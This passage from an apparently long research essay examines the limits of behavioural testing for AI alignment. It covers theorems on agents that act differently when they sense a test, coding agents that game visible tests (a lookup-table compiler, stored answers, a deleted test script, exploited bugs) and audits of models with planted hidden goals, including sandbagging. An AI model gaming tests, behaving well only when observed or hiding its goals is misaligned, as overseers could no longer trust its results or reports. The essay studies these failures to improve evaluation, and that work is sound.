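An appendix to the same paper describes a way around this problem. A poker player with a very strong hand calls a bet. Only one pair of cards could beat the hand, but the opponent has been playing very confidently. The player may want the money and be relying on the odds of winning, or may want to charm the opponent by losing and take the opponent's confidence as a sign of the winning cards. The player makes the same call in both cases.

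Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each player. One program estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the programs can tell the two players apart, if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that. Gillen's scheme depends on the same kind of understanding.

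Inspection has limits too. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that, under standard assumptions in computer science, nobody can formally certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. Deciding whether an ordinary feedforward neural network has a given alignment property for all inputs is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The problem is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation, meaning no method can solve every case. These results limit general methods, but engineers may still be able to prove things about a particular system, especially if they designed it to be easy to check.

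### Agents that respond to signs of a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers agents that may behave differently when something suggests a test. A history h is a record of what the agent has observed and done so far. A test E can produce only a finite set of histories, H_E. A hypothesis θ about the agent gives the probability of each action a in every history, including those outside the test:

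π_θ(a | h, z).

The extra term z is a signal, such as the wording of an instruction, that carries some information about whether E is under way. Santos-Grueiro calls an agent evaluation-aware if its actions depend on such a signal. This is narrower than the usual sense, which also covers an agent that notices a test but doesn't change how it acts. A hypothesis is *verifiable* under E if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities to everything the tester might observe.

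The theorem has three assumptions.

1. The tester sees behaviour only in the finite set H_E.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which the agent's actions depend on z.
3. Two different hypotheses agree about everything the agent does in H_E but disagree about what it does elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test that produces H_E can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of any record the test might produce is the product of the probabilities of the tester's and the agent's moves, averaged over the possible signals. The tester's moves have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption so do the agent's. Each record therefore has the same probability under both, and no rule that uses the record to choose between the hypotheses can do better than guessing.

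The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on everything the test can reveal, it follows almost immediately that the test can't separate them. The proof would hold even without any signal, for instance if a robot were careful in the corridors the tester used and careless in the others. Evaluation awareness is a reason to take the third assumption seriously, because it allows an agent to behave differently even on the same floor.

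Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a bridge over lava on a ten-by-ten grid. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the test, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails.

| Agent | Failures in the test | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
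| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs, so a larger test of the same kind would not have helped. The agent's failure rate in use is close to one half because half the layouts lack the cue that keeps it careful.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one answer when told it was being evaluated and another when told it was in use. It did so every time with the original wording, but gave the intended answer in only 15.9% of cases when the instructions were reworded. This shows that such a policy can exist in a real model, but not how often one arises when nobody trains for it. The drop in accuracy after rewording also suggests that such a switch can be fragile.

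The same paper gives a more hopeful result. Let I be the amount of information, in natural units, that everything the agent can observe gives it about whether it is in a test or in use, if both are equally likely beforehand. Then

difference in behaviour between test and use ≤ √(2I),

where the difference is the largest gap in the probability of any set of actions. If the agent has no clue at all, I is zero and it must behave the same way in both. If its only clue lets it guess correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005, and the gap is at most about 10 percentage points. Gillen's requirement that the planner should find no hint of a test inside the test is, in these terms, the requirement that I should be zero for the planner.

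### Where the proofs disagree

The two groups of results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about the agent. Brown and colleagues assume that the robot maximises total reward, so only one planner is possible, and a robot that minimises a reversed reward function is ruled out. They also test only whether the robot's rewards lie in the aligned set, and in the coffee example infinitely many do. The human can verify that w < 3d and d < 0 without learning the values of d and w.

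A robot that is careful only when someone is watching can still be rational. Suppose it minds wet floors only when the camera above the floor is on. Its rewards depend on a feature, wet floor on camera, that isn't on the human's list, which violates the assumption of shared features. If the human adds the camera to the list, a true answer to a question about wet floors with the camera off will expose the robot. The two built environments would also expose it, if the states included some with the camera off and the tester could see the robot's real policy there.

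Santos-Grueiro's tester can do neither, and can observe only the robot's behaviour in situations where a cue may be present. How much a test can establish therefore depends on what the tester already knows about the agent and whether the tester can reach the situations where a faulty agent would act differently.

### Evidence without proof

The unfavourable theorems do not imply that passing a test is no evidence at all. Santos-Grueiro explicitly rejects this conclusion, and a small calculation shows why it doesn't follow. Suppose the coffee robot's designers consider four possibilities, then film the robot once and see it take the dry detour.

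| Kind of robot | Probability before | Chance of the detour when filmed | Probability after one run | Probability after very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the detour | 30% | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| Takes the detour only when filmed | 10% | 100% | 22% | 25% |
| Chooses a route at random | 10% | 50% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| Always takes the shortcut | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The film can't separate the first two robots, and the odds between them stay at 3 to 1 however many times the designers repeat the run. But the probability that the robot is sound still rises from 30% to 67%, because the run excludes one faulty robot and counts against another. More filmed runs can raise it to 75% but no further. In general, the limit is

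P(sound) / [P(sound) + P(faulty but certain to pass)],

where both probabilities are those before the test. If the designers had given 30% to the robot that behaves only when filmed and 30% to the one that always takes the shortcut, one run would have raised their confidence to only 46%, with a limit of 50%. The theorem guarantees that such a limit exists if any faulty robot of this kind is possible. It says nothing about how probable that robot is, and the strength of the evidence depends on exactly that.

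*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies Mayo's standard of severe testing to safety claims, so the 0.1% of cases a system fails matter more than its score of 99.9%.

 	

It also matters where two indistinguishable explanations differ. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that builds on Armstrong and Mindermann's result, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes the same predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but anyone who only wants predictions can use either.

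The robot that minimises a reversed reward function is like the rival theory. It takes the dry detour in use as well as in the test, so the coffee arrives safely whichever explanation is true. The difference matters only if someone changes the planner, for example by correcting its supposed mistakes. A planner that maximised those reversed rewards would stay on the wet floor as long as it could. The robot that behaves well only when filmed is dangerous without any such change, because it acts differently once the camera is off.

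## Experiments with hidden software tests

Experiments are needed to measure how much tests miss in practice, because theorems can only show what a test could miss. Software is convenient for such experiments. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects programs with little supervision. Its user describes the program they want and often supplies some tests, and the agent keeps working until the program passes them. Researchers can then run hidden tests, which the agent never saw. The description and the visible tests correspond to g, the hidden tests to q, and the finished program to the plan.

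Code that passes its tests without doing its task was a problem long before language models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) recounts the case of GenProg, a system that evolved code by trial and selection. Given a list-sorting task, GenProg produced code that returned an empty list. This passed because the check tested only whether the output was in order, which an empty list always is. A hidden test comparing the input items with the output items would have caught this.

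### Features alone and in combination

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 programming tasks to measure how much better a program looks on visible tests than it really is. The smallest task, a parser for a common data format, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. About 93 more tests are hidden from it.

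Each visible test exercises one feature. For a database, one test selects rows, another joins two tables, and another groups rows that share a value. The hidden tests combine these features, for example in a single query that joins two tables and then groups the result. They add no new requirements, because the specification already says that people will use the features together. For every task, Zhao and colleagues also have a reference program that passes both sets, so the hidden tests are possible to pass. They then measure

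gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. The gaps between visible and hidden scores varied much more. Where the reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, which means that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's size, though size left most of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.21).

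Results also varied with the agent and its search strategy, but not in a consistent pattern. Zhao and colleagues tried three strategies: branching out from the best version so far, revising a single version repeatedly, and revising a single version while keeping the best one. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, did worst with the third strategy, while OpenCode, running several other models, did worst with branching.

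Searching for longer didn't close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. The same team had seen a gap grow in earlier experiments, where agents tried to speed up code for graphics chips. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a speed-up in the visible test was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a speed-up in realistic use. After 100 steps, it was 58 points higher.

In one run, Codex had to write a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. At one stage it had a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" only looked up which test program it had received and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search ranked it above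 the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

### Cheating or inability

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the reward hacking gap, and say a positive gap reflects an agent gaming the visible tests. The lookup table fits that description. But weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, which we would also expect if they were simply worse at programming.

An honest programmer of limited skill would also do worse on tests that combine features than on tests of single features, because combinations are harder to get right. If each feature of a program works in 95% of the situations a test might put it in, independently of the others, the program passes 95% of the tests that use one feature. It passes only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of those that use five, which leaves a gap of about 18 points.

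This explanation often seems to fit the programs better. Zhao and colleagues read a sample of them and found few deliberate exploits. The most common fault was what they call feature isolation. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because each feature had separate code. When a query joined two tables and then grouped the result, the grouping code couldn't find the columns the join had produced. Zhao and colleagues accept that the agent wasn't deliberately hacking in this case.

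Another experiment added tests of feature combinations to the visible set. This should shrink the gap if an agent can combine features but has had no reason to. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. Some agents apparently lacked the incentive to combine features and others lacked the ability, but the size of the gap isn't enough to tell which.

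People produce such gaps as well. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of a decade of work on software that fixes bugs, describes an early study by Smith and colleagues, who used one set of tests to guide repairs and an independent set to judge them. Repairs by novice human programmers overfitted the first set too.

A third possibility is that nobody thought of a requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and its developers checked it against a demanding public collection of more than 900 test programs. On the SpecBench compiler task, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid C programs, which the public collection didn't test for because it contained only valid ones.

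The 83.3% figure is probably too high, because 150 of the hidden tests came from the same public collection and so weren't really hidden from this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%.

The score on the hidden tests is more useful than the gap between the visible and hidden scores, because a program that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero.

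Researchers need to know in advance what cheating will look like to observe it directly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat in text games such as Wordle, including a file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code. They then had language models play the games. Their software recorded every time a model read the file or used the bug, so they didn't have to guess the model's motives from its score.

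In most of the games and models, cheating became more common as the game became harder. A model that can't win honestly has more reason to cheat, so cheating and inability are not really rival explanations. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. A model's record with one kind of cheating also poorly predicted its record with others. GPT-5.4 never read the solution file, but it used the bug in 28% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bug in only 8% of its runs, but it read the opponent's secret instructions in 34% of its games against another player.

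### A worked example with 70 solutions

The data in *EvilGenie* (2025) make it possible to calculate what one hidden test added. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from programming contests and gave agents ten minutes for each. The agent could see and edit the problem, a file of test cases and the script that ran them, so cheating was easy. Gabor and colleagues kept back 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

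The solutions fell into three groups. A legitimate solution is a real attempt to solve the whole problem. A reward hack stores the expected answers or tampers with the tests. A heuristic solution works on many inputs without solving the problem in general, for example by calculating the answer for small inputs and always returning 0 for large ones.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 145 problems whose tests were fair. Seventy of its solutions passed all the visible tests, a count calculated from the published percentages.

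| Solutions that passed the visible tests | Passed the hidden tests | Failed a hidden test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 61 | 2 | 63 |
| Reward hack or heuristic | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 64 | 6 | 70 |

Of the 70 solutions, 63 (90%) were legitimate. Of the 64 that passed the hidden tests, 61 (about 95%) were legitimate. Legitimate solutions passed 97% of the time and the others 43%, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favor of legitimacy. Failing changed the probability of legitimacy more, because only 2 of the 6 solutions that failed (33%) were legitimate.

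The detection power of 57% is based on only seven solutions, of which the hidden tests caught four, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 90%. At the lower end, a pass would raise the share of legitimate solutions from 90% to only 91%, while at the upper end it would raise the share to 99%. If the hidden tests had caught two more of the seven, nearly all the solutions that passed would have been legitimate.

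The calculation also depends on what counts as a fault. The two legitimate solutions that failed were too slow, so their failures were false alarms if the question is whether the agent made an honest attempt, but correct results if the question is whether the program works. By the second standard, 61 solutions were good and 9 were faulty, and the hidden tests caught 6 of the 9 without a false alarm. The share of good solutions was 87% overall and 95% among those that passed.

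Of the seven solutions, one stored its answers and six used a heuristic shortcut. The hidden tests caught the one that stored its answers and three of the other six. They missed the remaining three because Gabor and colleagues drew the visible and hidden cases from the same pool, which contained few inputs that would expose the shortcut. Hidden cases from the same pool are good at catching memorised answers, but the combined tests in SpecBench can catch more because they are a different kind of test from the visible ones.

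Gabor and colleagues also gave each solution to another language model and asked it to look for cheating, which worked better than running hidden tests. On the fair problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and, as far as they know, missed no cheating. However, they checked by hand only the solutions that some method had flagged and a sample of the rest, so a few of the 63 solutions counted as legitimate may have involved cheating. They also dropped the hidden tests when they later ran a wider range of models, so there is no equivalent table for newer models.

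### What the people in charge would accept

A hidden test only approximates what the user wants, and the user may disagree with it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, the agent reads a real bug report or feature request, then writes a patch, which is a change to the project's code. The agent never sees the tests that grade its patch, and most of them come from the patch that originally resolved the report or request.

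In a study published in March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether the projects would have wanted the patches. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed, and 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

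The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been accepted before. To adjust for this, METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 points lower than the scores from the hidden tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

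The reasons varied. Some patches didn't fix the problem, and some broke other code. Others were correct but were verbose or didn't match the project's style. The 24-point difference therefore includes both faults the tests missed and preferences they weren't designed to measure. Both matter for claim (a), which is about what the designers would accept.

METR lists several reasons for caution. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their patches after review. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the old human patches. The difference also ranged from 18 points in one project to 43 in another. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the agents tested were much weaker than current ones.

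Another limit is that METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. It checked this assumption on the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, and found one task where a valid patch had failed. But those patches weren't a random sample, and larger audits have found many more valid patches that failed tests.

### Good patches that fail

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For instance, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features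 that weren't in the description.

OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, which alone are 16% of the benchmark's 500.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed.

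Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for overly strict tests. Each model read a task and its tests and judged whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that failed the tests. On tasks that people had already judged, the pair flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones. The pair also flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

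In one of the flagged tasks, a form for entering dates crashes when somebody submits an enormous year. According to the bug report, the form only needs to stop crashing. But the test requires it to return exactly "0-0-0", so a fix that returns the user's original entry fails.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model relax the test requirements that were missing from the task descriptions. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Relaxing any test lets more patches pass, so they did the same to tests that neither model had flagged. Only 29% of the patches that had failed those tests now passed, and most of these came from five tasks. They read a sample from those five tasks and found that most of the patches were incomplete. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of good patches among the original failures.

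Tests that reject correct answers can also encourage cheating, because an agent that can't pass honestly may look for another way to pass. *EvilGenie* included nine problems with such tests. Codex stored the expected answers in four of those nine, compared with one of the 145 fair problems. Claude did so in three of the nine and three of the 145.

### Bad patches that pass

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite error. They used an AI model to write subtly wrong patches that passed the tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. They ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified. About 20% of the patches (2,184) failed.

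One task asks for a change to how a program hands a password to a database. The correct patch first converts the password to text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed it. Those patches failed when tested with a number as the password.

Making the tests stronger also made some of them too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the original solution. They corrected these tests before counting the failures, but designers of a specification test face the same trade-off whenever they add a requirement to q.

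Combining these results gives a rough idea of how well one pass on this benchmark indicates a correct patch. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and of the 15,000 attempts, 11,041 passed and 3,959 failed. Suppose that the 2,184 patches Yu and colleagues rejected were wrong, and that the 1,331 failed patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed tests were right.

| Attempts by 30 agents | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
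|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the original tests | 8,857 | 2,184 | 11,041 |
| Failed the original tests | 1,331 | 2,628 | 3,959 |
| Total | 10,188 | 4,812 | 15,000 |

On these figures, 87% of correct patches pass and 45% of incorrect ones do, so a correct patch is about 1.9 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one. A pass raises the probability that a patch is correct from 68% to 80%, and a fail lowers it to 34%. If only half of the 1,331 were really correct, the ratio would be about 2.3, and a fail would lower the probability from 63% to 17%.

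This estimate comes from two studies that may have used slightly different lists of agents, and both relied on AI models to write or relax the tests. Still, the ratio stays close to 2 under either assumption. Engineers had also already screened these 500 tasks to remove those with bad tests. Hand-written requirements for a new goal would not have been checked as carefully.

### When the hidden tests are not hidden

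The projects behind SWE-bench are public, so their old patches can end up in AI training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some of the original solutions from memory. These models had in effect already seen some of the answers, even though they did not see the tests while working on a task.

Passing an overly strict test is evidence of a leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes.

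Designers could use the same idea to check whether a planner has seen q. They might add an arbitrary requirement to q, such as serving the coffee in the blue mug from the back of the cupboard. If a plan used that mug and nothing else explained the choice, that would suggest q had leaked. The requirement should not count towards the verdict, or good plans would fail.

### From programs to goals

The SWE-bench tests are too strict because they come from one known solution, and the coffee agent's requirements about the kettle and the cupboard are too strict because they come from one familiar way of making coffee. The compiler that accepted invalid programs and the plan that pours coffee onto the desk both violate a requirement that nobody had written down. SpecBench suggests that q should include requirements that involve several parts of g at once, because something can pass every separate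 check and still not work as a whole.

Other findings depend on people being able to inspect software, which they mostly cannot do with goals. The worked example has a row for legitimate solutions only because people and AI models could read the programs afterwards. Anyone who opened the compiler with the lookup table could see what it did, and it would do the same for every user. The test results alone would not show which of the 64 passes were false. Designers may be unable to inspect the strawberry plan in this way, and nobody can yet reliably read an advanced agent's goals.

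The software tests also run the real program, whereas the agent in Gillen's scheme uses its own world model to predict whether its plan meets q. Wu and colleagues describe an early system for repairing PHP, a programming language, in which the repaired software helped determine whether it passed its own tests. The world model in Gillen's scheme is similarly used both to choose a plan and to check it. If it wrongly predicts that couriers cost nothing, the same error makes the courier plan look cheap and lets it pass the check on spending.

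Finally, a correct program can come from an agent that misbehaved. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test script on five of the fair problems, but all five solutions were correct and passed the hidden tests. The Qwen Team, which trains coding models at the Chinese company Alibaba, found in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that some models retrieved published solutions instead of working out their own. The tests couldn't detect this because they examined only the finished code. The team added a monitor that reads each step the model takes, along with a filter for badly written tasks. On three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of solving tasks by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the rate of honest solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

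A copied patch can be identical to one the model worked out itself, so even a perfect test of the patch would pass both. The monitor could tell them apart because copying leaves a trace in the commands a model runs. A difference in goals may leave no trace during a test, as with the coffee robot that takes the dry detour only when filmed.

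## Repeated and varied tests, and models with planted behaviours

Designers who want more evidence than a single pass can repeat the test or add a different one. Repeating it may reveal a fault that happened not to show on the first run, but a fault that the test can't detect on any run calls for a different test.

Let b be the share of faults that the test can never detect, and suppose that it catches each of the others with probability p per run. If the runs are independent, the chance that a fault gets through n of them is

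b + (1 − b)(1 − p)^n.

More runs shrink the second term but do not change the first. The table uses b = 0.3 and p = 0.5. The last column assumes that the designers start out 30% confident that g is right, and that g always passes if it is right.

| Passes in a row | Chance of missing a fault | Probability that g is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 40% |
| 2 | 48% | 47% |
| 5 | 32% | 57% |
| 10 | 30% | 59% |
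| Unlimited | 30% | 59% |

Five runs cut the miss rate from 65% to 32%, but no number of runs brings it below 30%. If b is that minimum miss rate, the likelihood ratio of a clean record can't exceed 1/b, which is about 3.3 here.

Repeating a test also rejects more sound specifications if the test gives false alarms. Suppose each run fails a sound specification 5% of the time, independently. Designers who require a pass on every run will reject 23% of sound specifications after five runs and 64% after 20. The extra 15 runs lower the miss rate by only about 2 points.

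The formula underestimates the share of faults missed when some are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the detectable faults each have a 90% chance of being caught in a run, and the other half each have a 10% chance. The average is still 50%, but five runs now miss 51% of all faults instead of 32%, because they miss most of the hard ones.

Rare faults occur in real agents. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a paper on one-shot audits, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs on one task. At that rate, a single run would look clean 84% of the time, while ten runs would expose the problem 82% of the time. Much rarer faults need far more runs. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a paper on auditing AI research agents, calculates that an event with a 1% chance per run has only a 62% chance of occurring in 96 runs. Designers who can do only 20 runs might as well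 count a fault that rare as part of b.

*Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to small AI explorers that search a virtual world for anomalies. Together, six explorers triggered more anomalies than one frontier model did. But all six act on the same trained policy, so if that policy never leads to a certain anomaly, adding more explorers won't uncover it. As a different check, a frontier model reviews the explorers' records for anomalies they triggered but didn't recognise.

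Tests share a blind spot when they all miss a fault for the same reason. If two tests each miss 30% of faults however often the designers run them (b = 0.3), and their blind spots are unrelated, only 9% of faults escape both. If the blind spots are identical, 30% escape both, and the second test catches no faults that repeating the first would not.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem in N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two versions will both fail on only one input in a million.

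In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before Knight and Leveson accepted a program, it had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. They used a different 200 for each program so that a common set wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an older program that had already been through several million tests.

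Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

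About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. In one example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student covered only one of these cases. They made the same geometrical mistake without copying from each other, and the specification didn't cause it.

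Knight and Leveson offer two explanations. Some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Or compilers and ordinary testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one person and leave the common misconceptions. If so, shared faults would make up a larger proportion of the faults that remain after careful checking than of those people originally made.

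The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer also wrote a program with several shared faults. Knight and Leveson counted every input on which two programs failed, even if the wrong answers differed, so comparing the answers might have exposed some of these failures. They conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

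It is also hard to show that two very reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify this assumption when failures are extremely rare. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, independence means they fail together once in 100 million. Confirming a rate that low takes hundreds of millions of runs, and anyone who can run that many could test the pair directly without assuming independence.

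The question has become practical again because language models write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with many versions of the same program. If one model writes all of them, they may well be less independent than the students' programs were. The same concern applies to auditors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an outside firm that audits an AI system using an AI from the same model family. For most kinds of fault, the firm finds and reports only 8.9% of what the system's owner missed. This figure is calculated from assumed catch rates, not measured, but it illustrates how a formally independent auditor can still miss the same faults as its client.

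### Ten reports on the same model

Knight and Leveson could check the radar programs' answers against a trusted program. Nobody has such a reference for an AI model's goals. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the truth about naturally arising misalignment is often unknown. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular fault, then test whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it.

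*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which the AI company Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams of researchers to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and the investigator had to find the goal behind them.

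Single investigations found the root cause 10–13% of the time, according to Anthropic's figures in TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of several investigations. That agent started with ten randomly chosen reports, according to Boyer's (2025) reading group notes, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

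If ten investigations succeed independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is between

1 − 0.90^10 ≈ 65% and 1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 75%.

The actual 42% is well below this range. Shared bad habits, such as the fixation on early hypotheses that Anthropic found in its investigators, don't explain the gap. All the investigations were of the same model, started from the same state and ran separately, so shared habits would already have lowered the 10–13%. They wouldn't make ten random reports any less likely to include a correct one than calculated.

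The loss probably came at the next step, when the combining agent had to pick one right report from nine or so wrong ones, though this is an inference, since the agent could also have pieced together an answer from incomplete reports. The difficulty of choosing matters because the formula for repeated runs applies only when one success in n runs is enough. That condition holds in a specification test, where a single "false" shuts the agent down, but when an audit produces ten conflicting stories, somebody still has to decide which one to believe.

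Shared blind spots are easier to see when there are several faults to find. Anthropic also used ten models, each with a different planted behaviour, and a third kind of agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations, found seven. Boyer describes a further experiment in which the investigator examined each behaviour 50 times and never identified two of them: storing the expected answers to software tests, and deliberately doing poor work on research tasks. If each investigation had even a 5% chance of spotting one of these, 50 would have a 92% chance of spotting it at least once, so missing it every time is unlikely to be bad luck.

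Another of Anthropic's agents had trouble with the same two behaviours, although its job was different. It received a description of each behaviour and had to write a test that could tell a model with that behaviour from a normal one. Anthropic reports that 88% of its tests worked and that the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours.

### What one method finds and another misses

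Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all. Some always flatter the user, some quietly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally.

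An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could chat with the model in every run. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Varied passages of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
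| Varied conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied questions with the first words of the model's answer already filled in | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Replies from a copy of the model whose internal activity they had shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, another AI model wrote the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well.

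The results differed widely between behaviours. Petri's summaries did slightly worse than chat alone overall, but they were much better at exposing models that defer to users who are wrong. The investigator found this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 of 64 with chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone. The methods are almost equal when these two behaviours are combined, with 78 successes for Petri and 77 for chat alone, so the overall comparison depends heavily on which behaviours the designers include.

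| Two runs on the same model | Finds deference to users | Finds concern for animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, twice | 46% | 99.6% | 73% |
| With Petri, twice | 87% | 82% | 85% |
| One of each | 74% | 97% | 86% |

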